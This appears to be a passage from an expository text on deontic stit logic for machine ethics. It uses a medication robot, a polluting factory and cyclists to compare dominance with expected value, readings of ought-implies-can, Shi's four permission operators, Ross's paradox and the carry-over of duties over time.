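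Part of the proof turns marks into values. The simplest values that meet its requirements are 1 for every history on which all agents make ideal choices and 0 for every other history. Suppose K1 and K2 are ideal for the robot and both of the patient's choices are ideal for the patient. Then h1 to h4 get 1, h5 and h6 get 0, and K1 and K2 each dominate K3. The permitted choices are the same as before, but K1 and K2 now tie, whereas with the ward's values neither was better in both states. No formula about obligation can express this difference, but it matters to someone revising the model. Raising h2 from 0 to 7 in the ward's table would make K1 dominate K2, which can't be predicted from the marks.

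Values have another advantage when things go wrong. Suppose the robot has left the medicine on the table, and at seven o'clock it can either collect the tablet or ignore it. If all histories after K3 have the value 0, the two choices tie and the robot has no further duty. Graded values avoid the tie, since a history on which the robot collects the tablet can have the value 5 and a history on which it doesn't can have the value 0. According to the Bochum notes, a modeller who uses only 0 and 1 has to reassign them at each moment. Van Berkel and Lyon's translation permits this because a history's value can change from moment to moment, whereas Horty gives each complete history one fixed value. Van Berkel and Lyon's result therefore doesn't show that every set of rules can be derived from a single ranking of complete histories.

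### Expected value in place of dominance

Dominance does not depend on the probability q that the patient cooperates. If the robot has an estimate of q, it can permit the choices with the highest expected value and keep the rest of Horty's definition.

- K1: 10 × q + 0 × (1 − q) = 10q
- K2: 6 × q + 6 × (1 − q) = 6
- K3: 8 × q + 0 × (1 − q) = 8q

K1 and K2 are equal when 10q = 6, that is, at q = 0.6.

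| q | K1 | K2 | K3 | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | 6 | 2.4 | K2 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 6 | 4.8 | K1 and K2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 6 | 7.2 | K1 |

Below 0.6, the robot must call a nurse (K2). Since this guarantees that the dose is taken (D), the robot also has a duty to see to it that the dose is taken, which it did not have under dominance. Above 0.6, the robot must hand over the medicine and no longer has that duty. It is then forbidden to call a nurse, even though that is the only choice that guarantees the dose.

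At q = 0.61, the robot must accept a 39 per cent chance of a missed dose for an expected gain of 0.1, which looks wrong. A ward that objects has probably set the value of a missed dose too high. If h2 and h6 are worth −10 instead of 0, K1 has the expected value 10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10, which reaches 6 only at q = 0.8. Dominance permits both K1 and K2 with either set of values. Expected value depends on how far apart the values are, so the modeller has to defend the numbers as well as their order.

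The robot's duties also change with its estimates. If a sensor reading raises q from 0.55 to 0.65, a call that was obligatory becomes forbidden, even though the ward's rules have not changed. An inspector therefore needs to know the robot's estimate of q at the time to determine what it was permitted to do.

The two methods don't contradict each other, provided that every history in the table has some chance of occurring and the patient's choice doesn't depend on the robot's. Under these conditions, a dominated choice always has a lower expected value than the choice that dominates it. Any choice forbidden under dominance is therefore also forbidden under expected value, and any obligation under dominance is also an obligation under expected value, whatever q is. In this model, the obligation they share is not to leave the medicine on the table.

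The proviso about the patient's choice matters because a dominated choice can have the highest expected value if it changes the probabilities of the outcomes. The Bochum notes illustrate this with a student who can study or slack. Slacking is worth 6 if the student passes and 2 if the student fails, while studying is worth 4 and 0, so slacking is better in both cases. But studying raises the chance of passing from 0.1 to 0.8, which gives it an expected value of 3.2, compared with 2.4 for slacking. Similarly, suppose a proud patient cooperates half the time when a robot holds out the medicine and nine times in ten when it leaves the medicine on the table. K1 then has an expected value of 5, K2 has 6, and K3, the dominated choice, has 7.2.

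A defender of dominance can answer that a patient who reacts to the robot decides after it, so the modeller should move that decision to a later moment. This is correct, but the patient then has a single choice at six o'clock, so there is only one state. K1, with values 10 and 0, must be compared as a whole with K3, with values 8 and 0, and K3 ≤ K1 is false because h5 is worth more than h2. No choice dominates any other, so all three are permitted, and the robot's only obligations concern what is already settled. This is a serious weakness when the agent is a robot, because people mostly respond to what a machine has just done.

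### Objections to ranking by value

Ordinary morality allows people to do less than their best, but Horty's definition seems not to. In the Bochum notes, Albert can do his utmost, which is worth 8 if he wins the medal and 5 if he does not, or take it easy, which is worth 2. Taking it easy is dominated and therefore forbidden. Most people would say that he may take it easy, although it would be better if he didn't. The medication robot's K3 might likewise be tolerable but second-rate.

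The definition already permits all incomparable choices, so the robot may call a nurse even for a patient who is about to cooperate. A modeller who wants to permit more can make the values coarser. If the ward treats every evening worth 8 or more as equally good, h1 and h5 tie, K1 no longer dominates K3, and leaving the medicine on the table becomes permitted. But the model then no longer shows that handing it over is better. Combining labels with values seems better. The labels determine what the robot may do, and the values rank the permitted choices. This also gives "must" and "ought" separate sources, whereas standard deontic logic uses one operator for both.

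Another complaint is that many duties don't depend on value. A robot that has promised a patient not to call a nurse has a reason not to call one, whatever the value of the outcome. *The Concept of Obligation in the Context of Decision Theory* takes this view and develops a theory of obligation that is deliberately independent of utility. It keeps the states of nature and the decisions from standard decision theory, but omits the set of consequences on which a utility function is defined.

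Horty's framework can accommodate some of these duties because it assigns values to whole histories, including what the robot does in them. For example, a broken promise can lower the value of h3 and h4. The translation from marks to values also shows that, at any one moment, suitable values can reproduce any set of permitted choices. But values chosen this way are derived from the duty, so they can't explain it. If the hospital already knows that calling a nurse is forbidden, it may as well label that choice as forbidden.

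Horty gives each history one value that is the same for all agents. Bartha objects that only a utilitarian can take this for granted. Even the gambling example depends on whose values are used. If the bookmaker's money counts as much as the gambler's, every outcome is equally good and the puzzle disappears. In the robot example, the values in the table could be the ward's or the patient's. A patient who would rather skip the medicine, and dislikes having a robot at the bedside, might value h1 to h6 at 4, 9, 2, 1, 5 and 9. K3 then dominates both other choices, so the robot ought to leave the medicine on the table. Bartha proposes letting the ranking vary from agent to agent and leaving some histories unranked. The dominance test still works after this change, because it needs only comparisons between histories, but someone must still decide whose ranking governs the robot.

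The last difficulty is that an agent with infinitely many choices may have no optimal one. With finitely many choices, there is always an optimal one, because dominance has no cycles. Suppose the robot can hand over the medicine after any delay of t minutes, where t is greater than 0, and the result is worth 10 − t. Halving any delay gives a better result, so no choice is optimal. "Every optimal choice ensures A" is then true for every A. If that is what it means for the robot to be obliged to ensure A, it ought to hand over the medicine within a minute and also ought to wait an hour.

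A longer definition, which van Berkel and Lyon adapt from Horty, doesn't presuppose an optimal choice. On this definition, an agent ought to see to it that A when, for every choice that fails to ensure A, there is another that

- dominates it,
- ensures A, and
- is such that every choice at least as good as it in every state also ensures A.

The robot now ought to hand over the medicine within five minutes, because any longer delay is worse than a delay of one minute, and every delay of one minute or less meets the five-minute limit. The robot no longer has the absurd duty to wait an hour. However, it also ought to act within one minute, within one second, and so on without end. It can meet any one of these duties, but whatever it does, it violates some of the others.

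The problem is mostly avoidable for machines, because a controller that runs on a clock has a shortest possible delay. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas assume that every agent has finitely many choices. Marks and labels both require at least one permitted choice, so the problem does not arise in this form with them. A modeller can mark every delay of under a minute as ideal.

### Ought implies can

If the robot ought to see to it that A, at least one of its choices ensures A. In a finite model this follows from Horty's definition, because some choice is optimal and every optimal choice ensures A. This claim is one version of the old principle that an agent can do what it ought to do. Van Berkel and Lyon formalise ten versions from the philosophical literature. They start from a model in which the ideal histories are the same throughout a moment but needn't pass through it, and determine which further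 conditions each version requires.

The second column of the table below shows what follows if A is obligatory. Several versions apply only to *deliberative* obligations, which exclude any A that is already settled.

| Reading of "can" | What follows | What the model needs |
|---|---|---|
| Logical possibility | ¬A is not also obligatory | at least one ideal history |
| Actual possibility | ◇A | at least one ideal history, and all ideal histories pass through the moment |
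| Ability | ◇[i cstit: A] | at least one wholly ideal choice, and all ideal histories pass through the moment |
| Violability | ◇¬A | deliberative obligation |
| Refrainability | ◇[i cstit: ¬[i cstit: A]] | deliberative obligation |
| Opportunity | ◇A ∧ ◇¬A | as for actual possibility, with deliberative obligation |
| Ability and opportunity | ◇[i cstit: A] ∧ ◇A ∧ ◇¬A | as for ability, with deliberative obligation |
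| Control | ◇[i cstit: A] ∧ ◇[i cstit: ¬A] | as for ability, with obligations the agent is able to see violated |
| Normative possibility | ⊗◇A | nothing further |
| Normative ability | ⊗◇[i cstit: A] | if a history is ideal, so is the rest of its choice |

The ability reading implies the actual possibility and logical possibility readings. The normative ability reading is independent of all three. It requires only that the agent ought to be able to do its duty, so it can hold even when the agent is unable to.

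If h1 is the only ideal history, an obligation can be actually possible but beyond the robot's ability. "The patient takes the dose without a nurse" is true on h1 and h5, so it is both obligatory and possible. No choice of the robot ensures it, however, because K1 also contains h2 and K3 also contains h6, where the sentence is false. Requiring a choice that contains only ideal histories excludes such duties, and Horty's ought satisfies that requirement automatically.

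Under actual possibility, a duty lapses once nobody can fulfil it. If the medicine drawer jams and the dose is missed on every history, the robot has no duty to ensure the dose. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas welcome this in their rules for cars. Once a rear-end collision is inevitable, the duty to avoid it ceases to hold, and the car's objectives update without further programming. The drawback is that a robot that jams its own drawer at five o'clock has no duty at six to ensure the dose. A modeller who wants the duty to persist even when it can't be fulfilled can use the weaker reading, logical possibility, and let the ideal histories lie outside the moment.

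Without violability, the requirement that a duty can be violated, the robot would have an empty duty to see to everything that is settled. Restricting the principle to deliberative obligations removes these cases by definition, which van Berkel and Lyon admit may look ad hoc.

Control is probably too strong a requirement for machines. When q is below 0.6, the robot must call a nurse and thereby see to it that the dose is taken. On the control reading, the robot would be excused from this duty because none of its choices ensures a missed dose. By the same reasoning, a lifeguard who could not ensure that a swimmer drowned would be excused from the duty to save the swimmer.

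## Saying what "permitted to bring about" means

The medication robot's permitted choices are K1, handing over the medicine, and K2, calling a nurse, since no other choice dominates either of them. K3, leaving the medicine on the table, is forbidden. Whether the robot may bring it about that the patient takes the dose still depends on what "bring about" and "may" mean. "Bring about" could mean guaranteeing that the patient takes the dose, as K2 does, or only making it possible, as K1 does. "May" could mean that at least one way of bringing it about is permitted, or that every way is. Shi combines these two distinctions into four kinds of permission.

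A choice ensures A when A is true on every history in it, and admits A when A is true on at least one. So a choice admits A exactly when it does not ensure ¬A. The four permissions are:

- Weak permission to admit, WA(A): some permitted choice admits A.
- Weak permission to ensure, WE(A): some permitted choice ensures A.
- Strong permission to ensure, SE(A): every choice that ensures A is permitted.
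- Strong permission to admit, SA(A): every choice that admits A is permitted.

No choice is empty, so a choice that ensures A also admits it. WE(A) therefore implies WA(A), and SA(A) implies SE(A). A strong permission does not imply the corresponding weak one, because "every choice that ensures A is permitted" is vacuously true when no choice ensures A.

If there is only one agent and nothing happens by chance, each choice has a single outcome. Ensuring an outcome is then the same as admitting it, so the four kinds of permission reduce to two, but a robot that works around people needs all four.

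### The factory on the river

Shi illustrates the definitions with a large new factory on a river. A small factory upstream can dump up to 60 grams of a pollutant a day, and the fish die if the two factories together dump more than 100 grams a day. If the new factory chooses to dump at most 40 grams, the total cannot exceed 100, so its choice ensures that the fish survive. If it dumps between 40 and 100 grams, the fish survive only if the other factory dumps little enough, so the choice admits their survival without ensuring it. If it dumps more than 100 grams, the fish die whatever the other factory does.

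Suppose the city permits the factory to dump any amount "as long as the fish are not killed". The factory may dump up to 100 grams if this means any amount that admits survival, but only up to 40 if it means any amount that ensures survival. A contract may also require the factory to dump a minimum amount each day. If the minimum is 30 grams, the factory can dump 35, which meets the contract and ensures that the fish survive. If the minimum is 50, no amount does both, though the fish might still survive if the factory dumps 60.

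| Permitted amounts (g/day) | WA(*survive*) | WE(*survive*) | SE(*survive*) | SA(*survive*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 100 | true | true | true | true |
| up to 40 | true | true | true | false |
| 30 or more | true | true | false | false |
| 50 or more | true | false | false | false |

Both strong permissions fail under either contract because 20 grams ensures survival but falls short of the minimum.

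Shi takes the stricter reading of the city's rule to mean that the factory should not dump more than 40 grams. SE(*survive*) alone does not impose that limit, because a strong permission sets only a minimum for what is permitted. It would also be true if every amount were permitted. The city must also require that no permitted amount admits the death of the fish. The full rule is SE(*survive*) ∧ ¬WA(¬*survive*), which permits exactly the amounts up to 40 grams. On the more generous reading, the rule is SA(*survive*) ∧ ¬WE(¬*survive*), which permits exactly the amounts up to 100 grams.

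### The four permissions at the bedside

The robot's case is similar, with the patient in place of the upstream factory. K2 ensures D, "the dose is taken today", while K1 and K3 only leave it possible.

| | D: the dose is taken | ¬D: the dose is missed |
|---|---|---|
| WA | true: K1 and K2 admit it | true: K1 admits it |
| WE | true: K2 ensures it | false: no choice ensures it |
| SE | true: only K2 ensures it, and K2 is permitted | true: no choice ensures it |
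| SA | false: K3 admits it and is forbidden | false: K3 admits it and is forbidden |

For D, only the strong permission to admit fails. The robot may not do just anything that could lead to the patient taking the dose, because leaving the medicine on the table could also lead to that.

WA(¬D) is true because the robot is permitted to hand over the medicine and the patient might then refuse it. Permitting the robot to run this risk is reasonable. SE(¬D) means that every way of ensuring a missed dose is permitted. This is true only because there is no such way, though it looks much worse than WA(¬D). Anyone who audits a specification by listing its strong permissions will find many empty ones like this. Checking WE(A) as well excludes them, because WE(A) requires a permitted choice that ensures A.

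### Why the usual definition permits too much

Most deontic stit logics define permission as the dual of obligation, as standard deontic logic does. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas write P[α cstit: A] for ¬⊙[α cstit: ¬A], so agent α has permission when it has no obligation to ensure ¬A. They explain this as meaning that α can ensure A without violating any obligations. That explanation describes WE(A), but the formula expresses WA(A):

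1. ⊙[α cstit: ¬A] is true when every optimal choice ensures ¬A.
2. Its negation is therefore true when some optimal choice does not ensure ¬A.
3. A choice that does not ensure ¬A has at least one history on which A is true, so it admits A.

In the robot model, P[robot cstit: ¬D] is true because the robot has no obligation to ensure the dose. On Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's explanation, the robot could therefore ensure a missed dose without violating any obligation, but in this model the robot can't ensure a missed dose.

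The mistake comes from where the negation stands. The earlier formula for "the robot may open the cabinet" was ¬O¬[r stit: p], with the inner negation outside the brackets. It denied that the robot must not open the cabinet. The dual of ⊙ has the negation inside the brackets, so it denies only that the robot must keep the cabinet shut. Moving the negation back outside gives a permission to ensure:

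¬⊙[α cstit: ¬[α cstit: A]]

This formula means that α is not obliged to refrain from seeing to it that A. The obligation inside it holds when no optimal choice ensures A, so the formula is true when some optimal choice ensures A, which is WE(A). It is true for D because of K2, and false for ¬D. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas already use an obligation of nearly the same form, with dstit as the inner operator, for a car's duty to refrain from causing a collision.

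Their definition causes no problem when A is a statement about what the agent sees to. Such a statement has the same truth value on every history in a choice, so a choice that admits it also ensures it. The definition therefore works for their permission to drive assertively, whose content is that the car does not deliberately see to it that it drives conservatively.

Lyon and van Berkel (2024) face the same difficulty in *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics*. They read ⊖, the dual of the ideal-world obligation operator ⊗, as "agent i is permitted to see to it that". ⊖A is true when A holds in at least one ideal world. Since only whole choices can be ideal, ⊖A means that some permitted choice is compatible with A.

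In one of Lyon and van Berkel's own examples, Jade and Kai are cycling towards each other on a two-lane road, and each can keep left or keep right. They collide if one keeps left and the other keeps right. British law requires both to keep left, so Jade's only permitted choice is to keep left. Kai could still keep right, so "there is a collision" is true in one of Jade's ideal worlds. On their reading of ⊖, Jade is therefore permitted to see to it that there is a collision, although none of her choices ensures one.

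Their reading of obligation has no such problem. If A holds in every ideal world, then every permitted choice ensures A, so "agent i ought to see to it that A" is accurate. Negation turns "every permitted choice ensures" into "some permitted choice admits", and the English reading no longer fits. The logic doesn't need to change, because its language also has an operator for choice, so one can express a permission to ensure A by writing ⊖[i cstit: A] instead of ⊖A. This formula is false for Jade and the collision.

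### Ross's paradox

In the early 1940s, Alf Ross noticed that deontic logic allows inferences that people would reject in conversation. If a child may eat an apple, standard deontic logic implies that the child may eat an apple or drink alcohol. The same happens with obligation, where "you must send the letter" implies "you must send the letter or burn it."

The problem comes from a property called monotonicity. An operator P is monotone if P(A) implies P(B) whenever A logically implies B. A implies "A or B", so if permission is monotone, permission to do A implies permission to do A or B.

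Both weak permissions are monotone, because a permitted choice that admits or ensures A also admits or ensures anything that A implies. In the robot's case, WE(D) implies that the robot may ensure that it either gets the dose taken or deletes the patient's record. This is odd, but it permits no further choice. The same choice, K2, makes both formulas true, so deleting the record becomes no more acceptable.

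One defence of the weak forms is that the longer sentence is true but unhelpful, like saying "the stapler is in my office or the copying room" when you know it is in your office. Bentzen (2009), in *Stit, Iit, and Deontic Logic for Action Types*, rejects this. He imagines an employer who tells an employee that she may work through July, when she may do that or go on holiday. The employer conceals part of the employee's rights by leaving out an option, but someone who knows the stapler is in the office conceals nothing by leaving out the copying room. "Or" normally adds information to a permission but removes it from a report of fact.

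Horty's "ought" also has the problem, since ⊙[i cstit: A] implies ⊙[i cstit: A ∨ B]. A deliberative obligation adds the requirement that the result is not already settled. Bentzen, who credits the point to Frank Veltman, shows that this requirement blocks the inference only when "A or B" is settled. A deliberative obligation to send the letter still implies one to send it or burn it whenever it is possible that you will do neither, which is almost always the case.

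### Free choice permission

Ross's paradox is a more serious problem when combined with another inference, free choice permission. Von Wright observed that someone who says "you may work or relax" normally gives permission for each and lets the listener choose. The principle is P(A ∨ B) → P(A) ∧ P(B).

Governatori and Rotolo (2019), in *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?*, show that no monotone permission operator can safely include this principle:

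1. A implies A ∨ B.
2. By monotonicity, P(A) implies P(A ∨ B).
3. By free choice, P(A ∨ B) implies P(B).
4. So P(A) implies P(B), whatever B is.

Free choice reasoning can lead to the conclusion that if anything is permitted, everything is. Bentzen reaches a similar conclusion from an obligation. If you must send the letter, then you must send it or burn it. It follows that you may send it or burn it, and therefore that you may burn it. The usual response is to reject the last step, the free choice inference from "you may send it or burn it" to "you may burn it". Bentzen thinks the mistake is in the first step, from "send" to "send or burn", and that rejecting free choice gives up ordinary language to keep a familiar kind of logic.

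Shi's weak and strong permissions resolve the conflict in opposite ways. The weak forms are monotone and do not validate free choice. If WA(A ∨ B) is true, then WA(A) or WA(B) is true, but not necessarily both. WE(A ∨ B) can be true when neither WE(A) nor WE(B) is. For example, K1 ensures that the robot hands over the medicine and the patient either takes it or doesn't, but no choice ensures both the handover and a particular response from the patient.

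The strong forms reverse monotonicity. If A implies B, every choice that ensures A also ensures B, so if all the choices that ensure B are permitted, all those that ensure A are too. The same holds with "admits" in place of "ensures". Free choice follows, and Ross's inference fails. SE(D) is true in the robot model, but the strong permission to ensure "the dose is taken or the robot leaves the medicine on the table" is false, because K3, which is forbidden, also ensures that.

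| Inference | WA and WE | SE and SA |
|---|---|---|
| from P(A) to P(A ∨ B) (Ross) | valid | not valid |
| from P(A ∨ B) to P(A) and P(B) (free choice) | not valid | valid |
| from P(A) to P(A ∧ B) | not valid | valid |
| from P(A ∧ B) to P(A) | valid | not valid |

The last two rows show a drawback of free choice. Bentzen objects that strong permission lets us infer "you may eat and hit the waiter" from "you may eat". The inference is less alarming given that a strong permission to eat is false if any available way of eating includes hitting the waiter. But then hardly any strong permission is true. For example, one way to eat a pear is to eat it while killing someone, and since that is forbidden, there is no strong permission to eat a pear.

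The robot has the same problem if it acquires a forbidden fourth choice, K4, which is to call a nurse and delete the patient's record. K4 also ensures the dose, so SE(D) becomes false, although K1, K2 and K3 are unchanged. The strong permission to ensure both that the patient takes the dose and that the record stays intact is still true. This is an example of the failure in the last row. Bentzen's illustration is that jumping from a plane may be safe with a parachute, but it doesn't follow that jumping from a plane is safe. He accepts that "it is safe to" is a natural reading of strong permission, but denies that people normally mean this by "may". For a machine, this meaning may still be more useful, since an engineer often wants to know whether every way of achieving something is acceptable.

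Bentzen's own solution applies permission to types of action, as von Wright did in 1951, rather than to propositions. An action type such as "eating a pear" is permitted if at least one acceptable action is of that type, so eating a pear can be permitted even though there is a murderous way of doing it. "Sending or burning the letter" is permitted only if there is an acceptable action of each type. This condition validates free choice and blocks Ross's inference. The solution requires two symbols for "or", one between sentences and another between actions, and Bentzen covers only actions performed at the same time.

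Free choice also fails in some ordinary rules. Governatori and Rotolo give the example of a dinner at which etiquette allows guests to eat or to talk, but not to talk while eating. A guest who is already eating may no longer talk. Governatori and Rotolo therefore restrict the principle so that, when a rule permits one option or another, each option is separately permitted unless it is forbidden in the situation.

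In Shi's terms, SE(*eat* ∨ *talk*) is false at this dinner, because eating while talking is one way of ensuring "eat or talk". We can instead write the etiquette as WE(*eat*) ∧ WE(*talk*) ∧ ¬WA(*eat* ∧ *talk*). The first two parts permit eating and talking, and the third forbids doing both at once. Bentzen calls it dogmatic to treat such rewriting as a full answer to free choice, and he is probably right about English. But someone writing a specification can choose the formula, and separate permissions are clearer than a single permission containing "or".

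Governatori and Rotolo use "strong permission" in another sense, also common in law. For them, something is strongly permitted if an explicit norm permits it, and weakly permitted if nothing forbids it. Their strong permission implies weak permission, but Shi's does not, as SE(¬D) showed. A specification that uses either term should therefore define it.

### What Shi proves about the four forms

Shi proves that none of the four operators can be defined from the other three, even though "admits A" means "does not ensure ¬A". Negating WE(¬A), for instance, turns "ensures" into "admits", but it also turns "some permitted choice" into "every permitted choice".

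The proof for WA uses a system with two agents and three states, s, t and u, in which every action is permitted and the basic sentence p is true only at u. Any formula without WA is true only at u, only at s and t, at all three states, or at none, because negation, disjunction and the other three permissions can't produce any other combination. But for one of the agents, WA(p) is true only at s and u, so no formula without WA is equivalent to it. The results require a second agent or chance, because with a single agent and no chance, WA is equivalent to WE and SA to SE. Even then, the weak and strong forms can't be defined from each other.

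Undefinability is relative to Shi's language, which has no operator for agency alone. In stit logic, □, xstit and the constant d, which is true when the agent's action is permitted, are enough to express all four:

- WA(A): ◇(d ∧ ¬[i xstit: ¬A])
- WE(A): ◇(d ∧ [i xstit: A])
- SE(A): □([i xstit: A] → d)
- SA(A): □(¬[i xstit: ¬A] → d)

Shi uses xstit because his permissions concern the next state. For D, which is already true or false at an index, cstit replaces xstit. WA(D) then reduces to the older definition of permission, ◇(d ∧ D), and SA(D) reduces to □(D → d), a definition of strong permission that Shi takes from Johan van Benthem. Both older definitions can therefore express only permissions to admit, not permissions to ensure.

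Shi also gives nine axiom schemes and four rules of inference, and proves that they are sound and complete. Everything they derive is valid, and they derive every valid formula. One axiom links the two weak forms:

WE(A) ∧ ¬WE(B) → WA(A ∧ ¬B)

For example, the robot has a permitted choice that ensures the dose, but none that ensures the dose without a nurse. It therefore has a permitted choice, such as K2, that admits the dose being taken with a nurse's help.

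One of the rules connects different agents and, surprisingly, lets a robot give people strong permissions by taking away their ability to use them. If the robot has a permitted choice that ensures the dose, then the patient has a strong permission to ensure a missed dose. But because agents are independent, the patient can't ensure a missed dose in that case, so the permission is empty.

The four forms also translate into alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), in which ⟨⟨C⟩⟩XA means that the agents in group C can together enforce A in the next state. WE(A) becomes "the agent can enforce A while acting permissibly", and SE(A) becomes "the agent cannot enforce A while acting impermissibly". For WA and SA, the group of all agents replaces the single agent. ATL cannot describe actions directly, so Shi copies each state once for every set of agents that might have acted permissibly on the way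 to it. This makes four copies of each state for two agents and 1,024 for ten. ATL also requires every combination of actions to have one result, so Shi adds an agent called Nature when chance affects the result.

Checking the formulas directly in Shi's models avoids the copying. To evaluate WE(D) and SE(D), the algorithm starts with all the robot's choices and removes each one that can lead to a missed dose. This removes K1 because of h2 and K3 because of h6. K2 remains and is permitted, so both formulas are true. For WA and SA, the algorithm only has to search for a single transition, such as one where a forbidden choice leads to D.

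The time this takes is at most proportional to |φ| × (|S| + |M| + |Δ|), where |φ| is the length of the formula and the other terms count the states, transitions and available actions. The number of transitions grows quickly with the number of agents, because every combination of their actions needs at least one transition. Ten agents with three actions each have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations in a single state.

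### Choosing a form for a rule

The right form depends on what the rule should guarantee and to whom. The negated forms are also useful, because ¬WA(¬A) is the obligation to ensure A.

| Rule | Formula | In the robot model |
|---|---|---|
| The robot has a permitted way of making sure the dose is taken. | WE(D) | true |
| The robot may take some risk of a missed dose. | WA(¬D) | true |
| Any sure way of getting the dose taken is acceptable, and there is one. | SE(D) ∧ WE(D) | true |
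| The robot may try anything that might get the dose taken. | SA(D) | false |
| The robot must make sure the dose is taken. | ¬WA(¬D) | false |
| The robot must not make sure the dose is missed. | ¬WE(¬D) | true |

WE usually best suits a rule that gives the robot a power, such as "the robot may give the evening dose". WA is too weak, because it would be true even if the robot's only permitted choice made the dose depend on the patient's mood. A strong form suits a rule that specifies a result and leaves the means to the robot. SA is rarely appropriate, since almost any act admits almost any result, but it can express a deliberately generous rule, such as letting a robot try every available exit in a fire.

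Prohibitions can be ambiguous too. "The robot must not bring about a missed dose" could mean either of the last two rules in the table. The rule ¬WE(¬D) places no restriction on the robot, since it couldn't ensure a missed dose, while ¬WA(¬D) would forbid K1 and leave calling a nurse as the only permitted choice. If a hospital wrote the rule in English and left the formula to a programmer, the robot could end up following either one.

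Correcting the model also affects the forms differently. Suppose the engineer allows for a busy nurse, so that K2 no longer ensures the dose. If K1 and K2 stay permitted, WA(D) is still true because both choices still admit the dose, but WE(D) becomes false. SE(D) stays true, but only vacuously, because no choice now ensures the dose. An engineer who had specified SE(D) alone would get no warning that the robot can no longer guarantee the dose.

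## Following permissions through time

A permission holds at a particular moment. Every choice leads to a new moment, where fewer histories remain possible and different choices may be optimal. The robot's next action can therefore end a permission or a duty, even if the rules stay the same.

Suppose that at six o'clock the patient has refused the medicine and only a nurse can change the patient's mind. The robot can call a nurse then or wait. If it waits, it can call at seven or not at all. A nurse always persuades the patient, but a late dose keeps the patient awake, and the ward sets the values accordingly. Let *taken* mean "the patient has taken the dose".

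| History | Does the patient take the dose? | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The robot calls at six | yes | 6 |
| It waits, then calls at seven | yes | 2 |
| It waits, then drops the matter | no | 3 |

At six, calling leads to an outcome worth 6, while waiting leaves open outcomes worth 2 and 3, so calling dominates waiting. The robot therefore ought to ensure F *taken*, meaning that the patient eventually takes the dose. If it waits, it must choose at seven between outcomes worth 2 and 3, and dropping the matter gives the 3. The robot then no longer has a duty to get the dose taken, because it neglected that duty, and instead ought to ensure that the patient misses the dose.

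If the late call is worth 4 instead of 2, nothing changes at six, but at seven calling is worth more than dropping the matter, and the duty persists.

| | At six | At seven, late call worth 2 | At seven, late call worth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot ought to ensure F *taken* | true | false | true |
| WE(F *taken*) | true | false | true |
| WE(¬F *taken*) | false | true | false |

In the middle column, the robot has gained a permission by violating a duty. If a late dose does the patient more harm than a missed one, this is the right result, and the robot was wrong to wait. The result is less acceptable if the 2 reflects how much the ward dislikes late calls, because a robot could then escape a duty by stalling. Either way, an inspector who checks only the robot's conduct at seven will find nothing wrong, because the violation took place at six.

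Permissions can also lapse when the robot has done nothing wrong. Suppose that at six the patient has not yet refused, and the robot can hand over the medicine or call a nurse. Handing it over is worth 10 if the patient cooperates. If the patient refuses, the robot can call at seven, for a value of 4, or drop the matter, for 3. Calling at six is worth 6 in either case. Neither choice at six dominates the other, so the robot may hand over the medicine and WA(¬F *taken*) is true, meaning that it may take some risk of a missed dose. Once the patient has refused, the robot must call, so its earlier permission to risk a missed dose does not allow it to drop the matter at seven.

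Other agents can change the robot's permissions too. Rong and Ding (2025), in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, write such a power as ◇[a cstit: Xφ], where φ is a statement about duties or permissions. In their example, a buyer can accept an offer for a phone and thereby see to it that, at the next moment, the buyer ought to pay and the seller ought to hand over the phone. A nurse may similarly be able to see to it that the robot has permission to open the cabinet from the next moment on. The formula needs X ("at the next moment") because what an agent ought to do at a moment is already settled at that moment. But ◇ expresses physical possibility, so the formula also covers a visitor who can press the nurse's button. To tie the change to a particular act, Rong and Ding therefore consider □G([a cstit: φ] → Xψ), which means that whenever a sees to φ,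 the new legal position ψ follows at the next moment.

### When duties carry over

It would be convenient if the logic itself guaranteed that unfinished duties carry over. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas test two plausible principles, and both fail.

- ⊙[α cstit: Xφ] → X⊙[α cstit: φ]
- ⊙[α cstit: Fφ] ∧ ¬[α cstit: Fφ] ∧ X◇[α cstit: Fφ] → X⊙[α cstit: Fφ]

According to the upper formula, if an agent ought to ensure that φ holds at the next moment, then at that moment it will have a duty to ensure φ. Let φ be "the robot has called a nurse". At six, the robot ought to ensure that φ is true at seven. If it waits, φ is false at seven on every history, so no choice ensures φ and the robot no longer has the duty.

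The late call worth 2 is a counterexample to the lower formula, even though the formula has a condition that seems to remove this difficulty. Under the formula, if an agent ought to ensure that φ eventually holds, does not do so now, and will still be able to at the next moment, then the duty remains. At seven the robot can still get the dose taken, but it no longer ought to.

Both counterexamples rely on an agent that acts against its duty. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore add a basic sentence that is true when the agent's present choice is optimal, which is the same job that the constant d does for permitted actions. With d in the antecedent, three principles are valid:

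- ⊙[α cstit: Xφ] ∧ d → X⊙[α cstit: φ]
- ⊙[α cstit: Fφ] ∧ d ∧ □¬φ → X⊙[α cstit: Fφ]
- ⊙[α cstit: φ ∨ Xψ] ∧ [α cstit: ¬φ] ∧ d → X⊙[α cstit: ψ]

The condition □¬φ is included because an agent that achieves φ now may have no reason to achieve it again. All three proofs use the earlier xstit result that whatever an agent ensures for the next moment is settled once that moment comes. In the principle about Xφ, the agent's present choice is optimal and so ensures Xφ. At the next moment φ is therefore settled, so every choice available then ensures it, including the optimal ones.

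This gives more than the principle needs, because the agent can't violate the duty that carries over. After calling at six, the robot "ought" at seven to ensure that the patient takes the dose only in the sense in which it ought to ensure the truths of arithmetic. The same is true of the other two principles, so none of the three ever carries a deliberative obligation forward. They are correct, but they can't be used to work out what a well-behaved robot still has to do.

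Shea-Blymyer and Abbas give one more principle, which does not assume optimal action:

⊙[α cstit: φ ∨ Xψ] ∧ [α cstit: ¬φ] ∧ X◇[α cstit: ψ] → X⊙[α cstit: ψ]

The principle fits the example of someone who ought to visit an ill relative today or tomorrow. If they don't visit today but still can tomorrow, their duty tomorrow is to visit. But the principle holds only in models that meet this condition: whenever the agent's choice rules out φ and leads to a moment at which the agent can ensure ψ, every optimal choice at that moment must ensure ψ. For an agent that has neglected its duty, this condition is the same as the principle's conclusion. The robot model meets it when the late call is worth 4 and fails it when the late call is worth 2. Whether a duty survives neglect depends on the values, so the modeller has to check them.

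### Duties after a violation

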